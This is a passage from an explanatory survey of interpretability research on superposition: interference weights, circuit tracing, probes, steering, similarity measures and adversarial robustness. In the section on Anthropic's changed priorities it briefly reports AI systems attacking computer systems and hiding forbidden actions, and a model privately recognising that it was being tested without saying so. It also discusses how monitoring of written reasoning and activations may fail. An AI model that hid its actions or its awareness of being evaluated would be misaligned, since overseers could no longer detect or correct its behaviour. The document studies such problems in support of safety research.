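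- Kendiukhov (2026) examined models of single cells, in which many latents matched entries in biological databases. When the study compared the latents with the effects of disrupting genes, only 3 of 48 proteins that regulate genes showed the specific response one would expect.

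## Why is computation hard to trace even when the features are known?

Suppose sparse autoencoders correctly identified every feature in a language model. We would know what each layer represents, but not how the model computes one layer's features from those of earlier layers. To learn that, we would also need to trace the connections between features. Superposition makes this hard because features with overlapping directions also have connections that serve no purpose.

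### A trillion connections

A feature writes to the residual stream by adding its output direction, and a later feature reads the stream by projecting it onto an input direction. The overlap of these two directions is the virtual weight between the features, which gives the first feature's direct effect on the second. Elhage and colleagues defined virtual weights for whole layers, as the product of one layer's output matrix and a later layer's input matrix.

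Suppose a million features write to a stream of width 4,000 and a million later features read from it. Each pair of earlier and later features has a virtual weight, which makes 10¹² in total. If each feature needed to influence a hundred later ones, only one virtual weight in 10,000 would be meaningful. Ideally the rest would be zero, but the two million directions contain only 8 billion numbers, so training can't set each virtual weight independently. Unrelated directions in 4,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.016, so almost no virtual weights are exactly zero.

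The accidental connections can easily hide the real ones. If a feature has a real connection of strength 0.05, about 1,600 of its million accidental connections should be at least as strong. A list of the feature's strongest connections would therefore contain mostly accidental ones.

Researchers call a virtual weight between two features an interference weight if it exists because feature directions overlap and is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Many remain after training because an interference weight does no harm while the first feature is inactive, and little harm if other connections outweigh it.

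Even a real virtual weight captures only a feature's direct effect on a later layer. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads clear parts of the residual stream by reading information and writing its negative. When this cancels a feature's signal before it reaches the later layer, the virtual weight between them stays the same.

### Interference weights in a toy model

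In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) found these weights by reinterpreting the toy model from *Toy Models of Superposition*. We usually treat that network as a model of storage, but we can also see it as a very simple computation that copies each feature to an output. The ideal weights are 1 from each feature to its own output and 0 to every other output. The network's virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW, where W is the matrix of feature directions.

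The five features arranged in a pentagon have 25 virtual weights. Five equal 1 and copy the features. The other 20 are interference: each feature has a weight of 0.31 to each of its two neighbours and −0.81 to each of the other two.

There are at least two more general ways to define interference. One is as the difference between the observed weights and the ideal ones. The other is based on the loss: a weight is interference if removing it doesn't increase the loss. These definitions can give different results. If a copying weight should be 1 but training has shrunk it to 0.8, the interference is −0.2 under the first definition, while under the second none of the weight is interference.

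Olah, Turner and Conerly trained two networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions from different random starting points. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. An earlier Anthropic study of a one-layer language model found a similar pattern in the connections between features and output tokens.

In this toy model, ignoring small weights would remove most of the interference. That stops working when the network has to compute something less uniform. When a network with 128 features in 16 dimensions had to imitate a random set of connections, many real weights were no larger than the interference weights. The language model had the same problem, for example in its feature for base64 text (data written as letters and digits).

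Measuring how every weight in a large model affects the loss would take far too much compute, so Olah and colleagues tested substitutes that need less, including a weight's size, how often it has an effect, and its average effect. These substitutes were much better at finding the weights that matter most to the loss than at finding every real weight.

It is unclear whether safety researchers can ignore interference weights. These weights are essentially noise, so they are unlikely to contain anything that training has built up, such as a circuit for deceiving people. But they do affect what the model computes, and Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that they help cause adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that fool a model). Olah and colleagues lean towards thinking that interference weights matter much less for alignment than real ones, but aren't fully convinced. They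 compare their study to preliminary experiments that a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

### A language model small enough to check

A year later, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a real transformer. Their model has one layer, a residual stream of width 256, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons and 2.9 million parameters. It has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and was trained on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. It has no normalisation, so its paths through the residual stream are fixed products of matrices.

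The MLP neurons are probably polysemantic, so the researchers replaced them with 4,096 features from a transcoder, a sparse model that imitates the MLP block. They then wrote out every virtual weight between the model's tokens, positions, features and output scores:

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| current token or position → score of each next token | 21 million |
| transcoder feature → score of each next token | 17 million |
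| current token or position → transcoder feature | 21 million |
| attended token or position → score of each next token, for each head | 84 million |
| attended token or position → transcoder feature, for each head | 84 million |
| pair of tokens or positions → strength of attention, for each head | 105 million |

The total is about 331 million, more than a hundred times the number of parameters. With a correction for the transcoder's errors, this expanded model gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

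One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model correctly predicts that "E" follows "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the output scores is for "utions", which would produce "ACETYLCHOLINutions". In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN". If training could have set this weight independently, nothing in the data would have made it large.

This is good evidence of interference because it involves only tokens, whose identities are known, so a poor dictionary of features can't explain it. But the loss was still falling when training stopped, so a longer run might have removed some of the interference.

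### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues gave the virtual weights two scores. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities. For a weight w that leads directly to a token's score, it is

½w² × average of s²p(1 − p),

where s is the activation of the weight's source and p is the probability of the token. Suppose one weight of 2 favours a token with a probability of one in a million, while another weight of 1 favours a token with a probability of 10%. When their source is active with s = 1, the first contributes 0.000002 and the second 0.045, over 20,000 times as much. A large weight can therefore be ineffective if the other paths make its token very unlikely.

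A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in the loss when the weight is removed, so it is negative for harmful weights. In the second case above, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.93 if the token is the correct one and lowers it by 0.07 if it isn't. The weight is therefore helpful if the token is correct more than about 6.5% of the time. Most weights help on some inputs and hurt on others, so estimating the average can take a lot of text. Turner and colleagues used a billion tokens to score random samples of weights.

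The "utions" weight was harmful and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second. The other top tokens were also plausible endings in capitals.

Sorting weights by effectiveness didn't always matter, since a feature for Chinese text already had sensible connections among its largest weights. But for a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, the largest weights connected it to Arabic script. Sorting moved these down the list but left some harmful weights mixed in with the helpful ones.

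Another feature was active on line breaks in computer code, but its direct weight from the line-break token was weak, and its largest positive weights came from positions in the text. The position weights were misleading because an opposite input through attention cancelled nearly all their variation. Attention to nearby code activated the feature, while strongly negative direct weights from other kinds of white space kept it inactive on those tokens. These negative weights stood out when measured by effectiveness, but a search for the largest positive weights would have missed them.

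In a sample of 1,111 weights, the least effective had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each of the six groups, the most effective helpful weight was at least about ten times as effective as any harmful one. This makes sense, since training creates much more pressure to correct a harmful weight that often changes the output than one that rarely does.

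### Removing the interference is not enough

The researchers then removed virtual weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The complete model had a loss of 3.38 nats per token. An increase of 0.01 nats means the probability of the correct token falls by about 1% on average.

| Share of virtual weights kept | Number kept | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
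| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |

Removing the smallest virtual weights first did far more damage than removing the least effective ones first. But even removing weights by effectiveness did not make the model small enough to read. When only 1% of the virtual weights remained, about as many as the original model has parameters, the model's predictions were much worse.

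A better score probably wouldn't help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 48% were helpful on average and 13% had no effect. Many of the helpful weights contribute very little, so one could drop most of them, but millions would remain. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of all virtual weights (about 8 million) provide 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% (about 45 million) provide 99%. These estimates add up the effects of removing one weight at a time, and removing many together could do more damage.

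In total, the harmful weights in the sample raised the loss by only about a thirteenth as much as the helpful ones lowered it. Interference in this model is therefore a bigger problem for people reading the weights than for the model's predictions.

Turner and colleagues suspect that the description is still so long because tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units. For example, if 1,000 tokens that end words all make 1,000 tokens that begin words more likely, listing every connection takes a million weights. With one unit for "ends a word" and one for "begins a word", it takes 2,001. Nobody has found units that simplify the whole model in this way. Some of the transcoder's features are also polysemantic, and the attention heads probably are too.

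### Tracing one prompt at a time

One way to avoid the full set of virtual weights is to explain only what a model does on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method for this at Anthropic, and Olah and colleagues report that its main purpose was to avoid interference weights. It works as follows:

1. **Train a transcoder.** Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder reads the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output, so its features replace the block's computation. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
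2. **Replace the MLP blocks.** The transcoder's features take the place of the neurons. The attention heads remain.
3. **Correct and freeze the model for one prompt.** The researchers add back whatever the transcoder got wrong on this prompt. They also fix the attention patterns and the scales of the normalisation layers at the values they had in the original model. The result has exactly the original outputs, and the direct effects between features are now linear.
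4. **Draw the graph.** Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the transcoder's errors and the possible output tokens. The strength of each link is the activation of the first node times its virtual weight to the second. The virtual weight includes paths through the frozen attention heads.
5. **Prune the graph.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers keep only the nodes and links with the most influence on the output.
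6. **Test the result.** They change features in the original model and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

Step 4 eliminates most interference weights, as in this made-up example of the inputs to one feature:

| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Strength of link |
|---|---|---|---|
| feature A | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| feature B | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| feature C | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
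| error | – | – | 0.1 |

The links add up to 1.4, the feature's total input before its threshold. Feature C has the largest virtual weight, but it adds nothing because it is inactive. If 100 of a million features are active on each side, only 10,000 of the 10¹² virtual weights remain, and pruning removes most of the weak ones. An interference weight between two active features can remain after pruning, but it belongs in the explanation because it affected the computation on this prompt.

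Ameisen and colleagues used such a graph to study how a model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after seeing "(N". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activated features for saying that word's first letter in the right place. These promoted a feature for saying "DAG", the model's answer.

### What the error nodes hide

The graph reproduces the original output exactly only because it includes the errors as corrections. Without these corrections, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, with 10 million features, predicted the same next token as the original model on half of the test prompts. The researchers had chosen prompts on which the original model's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%. The average reconstruction error was 11.5% for this transcoder and 21.7% for one with 30 million features trained on Claude 3.5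 Haiku.

An error node contains everything the features did not reconstruct at one point in the model. It has no incoming links, so a path traced backward to it stops there. If the model relies on a feature that the transcoder has not learned, the graph shows that some unexplained part of the computation mattered, but not what it was or where it came from.

Small errors compound along a path. If a fifth of every node's input comes from errors, only about half of the influence can be traced back through three steps. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that can be traced to the input tokens rather than to errors. On one example prompt, the score was 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for separate transcoders for each layer, partly because the separate transcoders had longer paths.

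But shorter paths may leave out steps that the original model takes. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from the separate transcoders had a path with seven steps, all features for Copenhagen. The graph from the cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features in the first layer. It also left out how features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other from layer to layer in the larger graph. If these features also reinforce each other in the original model, the simpler graph misrepresents how the model works.

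Experiments on the original model suggest that the graphs are useful but imperfect. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the frozen model and to the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers.

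Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended to a particular token. In the acronym example, "National" seemed to have almost no influence, and the researchers suspect that it mainly affected the attention patterns. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains attention patterns in terms of features and adds those explanations to the graphs.

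### One prompt is not the whole model

Even a perfect graph would cover only one prompt. If it contains no feature related to deception, such a feature could still influence the answer to a different prompt. We could look at more prompts, but a problem that appears only in rare situations could be missing from all of them. To rule it out, we would need to know which connections can matter on any input, so we would have to return to analyzing the full set of virtual weights.

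Studying a narrow task is a useful compromise. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense. For example, some features were active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and directly promoted answers ending in 5. Others estimated the size of the answer. The model combined several such shortcuts instead of following one procedure for addition.

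This worked because the task excludes most features, and therefore most interference weights. But we can only choose the right prompts if we know which behaviour we want to understand. We can extend the idea to ordinary text by scaling each virtual weight by how often its two features are active together. This could also miss rare behaviour, because a connection between features that are never active together in the sample would be scaled to zero.

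### Decomposing the weights instead

Another approach is to split up the model's weights directly, without first looking for features in its activations. Shi and colleagues treat this as one of the four main families of methods for recovering features. Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), in the same paper that included the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions.

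APD splits the trained weights into components, optimized so that they add up to the original weights, as few as possible are needed on any one input, and each is simple. Suppose one component of a weight matrix detects French and promotes French words, while another detects legal text and promotes legal terms. On a French recipe, removing the legal component would not change the output. The components would then describe what the network does as well as what it represents.

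The later method Stochastic Parameter Decomposition uses simpler components, each of which reads one direction and writes another. It estimates which components are necessary for an input by randomly removing some, which makes the method more robust and easier to apply to larger models. According to Turner and colleagues, follow-up work has applied it to small transformers, including GPT-2. These models are far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, for which researchers already have transcoders.

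VPD, a more recent method from the interpretability company Goodfire, also decomposes a model's parameters. Turner and colleagues expect both APD and VPD to face interference weights. A component in one layer writes a direction to the residual stream and a component in a later layer reads one, so the two have a virtual weight between them even if they are unrelated. Weight decomposition might find better units, but those units would still share a residual stream of the same width.

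Weights in superposition may also not be a simple sum of components. Olah and colleagues give the example of two features that share one dimension, one stored as a positive number and the other as a negative one. If the network has to double both features, a single weight of 2 is enough. If each feature had its own component with a weight of 2, the components would add up to 4. One could call the shared weight a single component that doubles numbers, but this is less natural when features overlap only partly and share part of their weights.

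### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ambitious interpretability, which aims for a complete account of a model's mechanisms, from pragmatic interpretability, which focuses on particular safety tasks. Anthropic's interpretability team long concentrated on the ambitious kind. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that the team had shifted its focus over the previous year towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

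Some of the reasons would apply even if neural networks had no superposition:

- Safety researchers already need interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour and catch it during training and use.
- Reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become a less reliable way to monitor it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.
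- AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did this.

Lindsey also writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to obtain. Interference weights are probably part of the difficulty, but so are imperfect features, unexplained attention and the large number of useful connections. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had described a change similar to Anthropic's, away from ambitious reverse-engineering, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

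Translating a model's internal activity into text has proven easier than tracing its computation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses two copies of the language model. One is trained to describe an activation vector in words, and the other is trained to rebuild the vector from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped auditors find cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

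The method needs neither a list of features nor a map of their connections. But training rewards a description if the second copy can rebuild the vector from it, whether or not the description is true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods. A description of one activation vector also doesn't show how the model computed that vector.

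## How does overlap affect probes, steering and robustness?

A probe needs only one direction to check for a property, and steering needs only one direction to add to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Overlap still affects both, because the same dimensions also carry all the other features. Overlap can also make two similar models look different, and it may help attackers fool a model.

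### Probes that miss a feature

When two features share one dimension as +1 and −1, a linear probe explains only half of each feature's variance, but it can still detect a feature well. If each feature is active 5% of the time, a threshold of 1/2 detects 95% of the first feature's occurrences with no false positives.

Other arrangements defeat the threshold as well. Suppose one dimension stores two on/off features as h = f₁ + 2f₂:

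| Active features | h |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| first only | 1 |
| second only | 2 |
| both | 3 |

A nonlinear readout recovers both features exactly, because each combination of the two gives a different value of h. But the first feature is on when h is 1 or 3 and off when h is 0 or 2, so no single threshold can separate on from off. If each feature is active 5% of the time, a threshold of 0.5 catches every occurrence of the first feature, but about half of its detections are false. The best linear estimate of the first feature explains only 20% of its variance. Real features vary in strength, which would make the four combinations harder to tell apart, so networks may rarely use this kind of code.

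A linear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also points out. A more flexible probe might find the feature, but it might also learn to compute the property itself. One check is to train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If the probe learns them almost as well, its success on the real property is weak evidence that the model represents that property.

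### Probes that find something else

A probe can also pick up a feature that tends to occur with the intended one. A common way to find a direction for feature A is to subtract the average activation on texts without A from the average on texts with it. Suppose feature B is active, with value 1, in 80% of the texts with A and 20% of the others. If all other features are equally common in both groups, the difference is w_A + 0.6w_B.

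If the two directions have length 1 and are at right angles, this probe returns 1 for a text with only A and 0.6 for a text with only B. With an overlap of 0.2, it returns 1.12 and 0.8. The false reading rises from 60% to 71% of the true one, but most of the error comes from the choice of texts and would occur even without superposition.

Balancing the texts for B would help, but only with correlations that someone has noticed. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that any direction found from a limited set of contrasting examples may contain other factors that happen to co-occur in the data. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compared ordinary probes with probes trained on correlated but inessential features, and found that the ordinary probes often reached high accuracy while relying heavily on such features.

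Even an accurate probe for the right property reveals little about how a model organises its activations, since many properties can also be read from wide random networks. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) suggest also predicting the activations from the properties. In a simulation with two underlying numbers and a layer of width 1,024, linear probes recovered both numbers almost perfectly from trained and random networks alike. In the other direction, the two numbers explained 99% of the variance in the activations of a network trained with strong weight decay, 78% without weight decay, and about 20% in a random network. In six pretrained vision models, the tested properties explained more of the activations than they would in a random network, but were far from dominating them.

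A low score on the reverse test is unsurprising for a layer in superposition, because one feature among 100,000 accounts for very little of the variance, however accurately the layer represents it.

### Steering moves more than its target

Adding a·w_A to an activation vector changes the projection onto each other feature's direction by a(w_A·wⱼ). Here is a small case with a = 4:

| Feature | Overlap with w_A | Reading before | Reading after |
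|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | −0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If later layers treat a reading above 1/2 as active, steering towards A has also switched B on and C off.

We could protect B and C by removing the parts of the steering vector that point along their directions, though this would weaken the effect on A. But we can't protect every feature this way. When features far outnumber dimensions, the other features' directions normally span the whole space, so no nonzero vector is at right angles to all of them.

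In the earlier example of 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, a steering vector of length a typically changes each unrelated reading by about 0.032a. If the directions are random and no other features are active, a length of 4 pushes about four unrelated readings above 1/2, and a length of 8 pushes about 2,400 above it. This might be one reason steering often works at moderate strength and then suddenly ruins the output.

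The best measurements suggest that accidental overlap is not the main cause of steering's side effects, although Ivanov and colleagues present these effects as a consequence of such interference. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) steered three language models towards 67 behaviours and scored the effect of each on the others. On average, steering one behaviour affected 33% to 50% of the others, or about 22 to 33 behaviours. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards taking initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering its detection of harmful intent affected only nine.

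Random steering directions changed the scores by only about 0.007. A random direction overlaps with unrelated features about as much as a real feature's direction does, so if accidental overlap alone explained the disruption, random steering should have been disruptive too. It seems more likely that the steered behaviours share features, or that later layers compute one behaviour partly from another, and either could happen even if features were perfectly separated.

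In *GEMS*, Deng (2026) tried to remove interference between steering vectors. Deng added vectors for empathy, accountability and minimalism at 12 layers of Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model. With one vector at a time, the final activation had a cosine similarity of 0.64 to 0.66 with the intended direction. With all three at once, the similarities fell to between 0.38 and 0.43.

Deng blames the overlap between the vectors, which had pairwise cosines of 0.74 to 0.87, but the length of the activations is a more likely cause. It grew to as much as 3.4 times the normal value, which may have disrupted later layers. Three vectors of equal length with pairwise cosines of 0.8 have a sum whose cosine with each of them is 0.93, compared with 0.58 for three perpendicular vectors. Overlap should therefore reduce these similarities less, even though it makes the sum express mostly what the three vectors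 have in common.

Deng's method, GEMS, deals with both problems. It makes the vectors perpendicular to each other and to the attention block's output, then restores the output's original length. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 92% without steering, 98% with GEMS and 4% when Deng added the vectors directly. But GEMS gave the three vectors weights of only 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04, so the original output still accounts for about 98% of the squared length. These small weights may explain much of the preserved accuracy. Making the three vectors perpendicular also prevents interference only among them, not with the model's other features.

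### Identical features can look different

Researchers often compare two networks by giving them the same inputs and measuring how similar their activations are. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how similar each network's activation vectors are for every pair of inputs, then correlates the two networks' sets of similarities. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares these similarities in a slightly different way. A third method predicts one network's activations from the other's with linear regression.

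Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show that all three depend on how the networks arrange their features, as well as on which features they have. If f and f′ are the feature values for two inputs, the inner product of their activation vectors is fᵀGf′, where G is the table of overlaps between feature directions. For independent features with mean zero and equal variance, the RSA and CKA scores of networks a and b both approach

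Σ Gᵃᵢⱼ Gᵇᵢⱼ / √(Σ (Gᵃᵢⱼ)² · Σ (Gᵇᵢⱼ)²),

with each sum taken over all i and j. The feature values have dropped out, leaving only the two tables.

Suppose two networks store the same four features in two dimensions as antipodal pairs. Network a pairs feature 1 with 2 and feature 3 with 4, while network b pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Each network's table of dot products between feature directions has four 1s on the diagonal and four −1s elsewhere, but the −1s are in different places. The similarity score between the tables is therefore 4/8, or 0.5, and linear regression from one network's activations to the other's explains half of the variance. Yet a ReLU readout recovers the features equally well from both networks.

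When two networks arrange the same d features in m dimensions in unrelated random ways, the score is about m/(m + d). With 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the networks would score about 0.01 despite having exactly the same features. The scores can also rank pairs in the wrong order. In simulations, some pairs of networks that shared only part of their features scored higher than pairs with identical features packed into fewer dimensions.

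If this is right, comparing recovered features should give higher similarity scores than comparing activations, and in simulations it did. SAEs trained with access to the true features brought the similarity close to 1, and SAEs trained only on activations achieved much of that increase, provided the layer was wide enough for compressed sensing to work. Liu, Issa and colleagues then tested the vision models DINO and CLIP. In most comparisons, one model's SAE latents predicted the other's activations better than the first model's raw activations did.

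The test on real models is less convincing than the mathematics. The researchers trained the SAEs jointly, and part of the training objective was to reconstruct each model's activations from the other's latents. The latents also outnumbered the original dimensions two to one and came from a nonlinear encoder. Such latents might predict the other model better even without superposition.

### How small overlaps can add up to an attack

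Superposition could make a model easier to fool with small changes to its input (adversarial examples), because one readout combines small contributions from many features.

In the layer with 100,000 features, suppose an attacker can make any set of changes to the feature values with a combined Euclidean length of 0.1. If the target feature overlapped with no others, the attacker could raise its reading by at most 0.1. With evenly spread directions, the attacker can change every feature in proportion to its overlap with the target, typically by 0.0003. Together, these changes raise the target's reading by 1, which makes an inactive feature look fully active. For directions of length 1, the largest possible squared change in the reading is proportional to 1/Cᵢ, where Cᵢ is the target feature's share of a dimension.

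Elhage and colleagues found that their toy model's vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, and that it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They also noted that adversarial examples have good explanations that don't involve superposition.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with a stronger attack on networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip when the features formed antipodal pairs, so it depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are. Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by changing how sparse the features were. This also changed the inputs under attack, but they argue that the change in inputs should have weakened the trend.

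*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task that avoids some of these difficulties. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. The researchers can therefore check whether an attack fooled the network or changed the correct answer. The network compresses the input through a narrow layer, then scores each class by projecting the compressed input onto that class's direction.

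In this linear network, the most efficient way to move the prediction from one class to another is to change each input in proportion to

v·(w_target − w_source),

where v is the direction that the input adds to the narrow layer. Attacks found by an ordinary search matched this formula closely, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. Three controls tested whether superposition was responsible:

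- **No compression.** When the layer had one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any tested strength.
- **Fixed width.** When the width stayed the same and the number of classes grew, accuracy under attack fell steadily.
- **One separate class.** When training kept one class direction at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes left that class's inputs alone.

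Together, these results are strong evidence that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability. The fixed-width control is the weakest evidence, because adding classes also makes the task harder. The uncompressed network can solve the task exactly, so the experiment removes every other source of error that a real network might have.

The arrangement of features also determined whether an attack on one network worked on another. Only 5% of attacks transferred when the inputs were independent, because different training runs produced different arrangements. The transfer rate was 98% when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement in every run.

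Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the class scores. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted how attacks affected the other classes' scores, with a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16 but attacks still succeeded, so interference between classes explains little of the wider layer's vulnerability. In models without the narrow layer, increasing weight decay made the activations vary in fewer directions and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

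Overlaps between classes correlated at 0.80 to 0.99 across networks trained from different random seeds. Real networks may therefore arrange their features more consistently than the random networks in the similarity analysis above do, at least when the features are class labels.

### Does robust training reduce superposition?

If superposition makes networks vulnerable to attacks, training them to resist attacks might reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis found that it did in toy models. Networks trained on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs stored fewer features per dimension, and the average interference was about half as large.

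Gorton and Lewis couldn't measure superposition directly in ResNet18, an image classifier, so they trained SAEs on versions with different levels of robustness. With the same number of active latents, SAEs reconstructed the more robust versions better. They took this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. But activations that vary in fewer directions are also easier to reconstruct, whether or not the features overlap. In another test, a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many latents in the last stage as clean images did. This is consistent with the attack working through many features, but a weaker attack hardly changed the number of active latents.

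*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that robust training makes a network drop features that an attacker can easily disrupt. Elimadi tested this on the same toy model, multiplying the values of 30 features by 6 to make them strong and the values of 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. The robustly trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels. At the two highest levels, the network with ordinary training dropped none.

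The result is clear, but the design nearly guaranteed it. The attacks could change the input by 10% of its average length. When features are inactive 90% of the time, this is roughly 0.9, more than four times the largest value a weak feature can take, so an attacker could erase or fake any weak feature. Natural images may not divide so neatly into strong and weak features.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that robust training can also have the opposite effect. They estimate the number of features from each SAE latent's share pᵢ of the total activation:

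F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four latents with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give about 2.6. The measure of superposition is F divided by the layer's width. In toy models, it correlated at 0.94 with a known measure.

In small image classifiers, robust training increased F up to twofold with two classes and reduced it by up to 60% with ten. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their features by this count, while late layers had up to four times as many. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks add features for defense when they have spare capacity and have to drop some when they don't.

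This contradicts the prediction that robustness always requires less superposition, but F is an indirect measure. F can rise when the same latents are active more evenly, without any new features or overlap, and it depends on how well the SAE works. A network could also become more robust by rearranging its features so that they interfere less, even as their number grows.

The missing experiment for ordinary deep networks would change superposition directly, hold width and accuracy constant, and measure robustness. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in ResNet18, and the narrow layers in the vision transformers changed width, and sometimes accuracy, along with superposition. On CIFAR-10, accuracy without any attack fell from 89% with ten dimensions to 59% with two. None of these studies attacked a language model. Stevinson and colleagues expect attacks to exploit whichever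 weakness requires the smallest change, so superposition could matter a great deal in a narrow layer and hardly at all in a wide one.

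## Do real networks store unrelated features in the same neurons?

In some toy models, superposition causes one neuron to represent several unrelated features. For years, most interpretability researchers assumed that the MLP neurons of large language models work the same way, which was a major reason they trained sparse autoencoders instead of interpreting the neurons directly. Several studies from 2026 dispute this assumption, with good evidence that strong neuron activations are much easier to understand than older work suggested. Their evidence against neurons sharing unrelated features is weaker, because some of their main measurements would give similar results in a network that computes in superposition.

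### The older evidence

The first example was a single circuit in a single network, InceptionV1. In 2020, Olah and colleagues described how a car detector in one layer of that network feeds several neurons in the next layer that mostly detect dogs.

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and colleagues reported that early layers of language models detect compound words such as "social security" through combinations of neurons that each respond to many unrelated phrases. The activity of one such neuron is weak evidence of which phrase is present, but the combined activity of several can identify it.

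Attempts to label neurons in bulk also found few that were interpretable. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) studied a one-layer language model on the assumption that its MLP layer probably represents more features than it has neurons. The median neuron scored 0 on an interpretability scale from 0 to 14, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, an OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to explain neurons found only about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. This matches the earlier count for GPT-2, which required an explanation to capture more than half of a neuron's variance.

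A neuron can get a low score of this kind even if it represents only one feature. Suppose its value is 10 on the 1% of tokens where the feature is present, and varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1.2 on the rest. A perfect description of the feature would explain only 41% of the variance, so the neuron would fail the test. But if the small values hardly affect the model's output, we would still understand most of what the neuron does.

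### A second look at InceptionV1

Nick Cammarata, who helped find the car circuit and co-wrote the 2020 paper, no longer believes that the circuit shows superposition. Now at Goodfire, he started much of the current dispute with his October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that no later neuron reads the car feature back out of the dog neurons, so the network had not stored it there for later use. He sees the circuit as ordinary generalisation and composition. He also writes that it is the only such circuit he has ever seen, and that he knows of no other published example.

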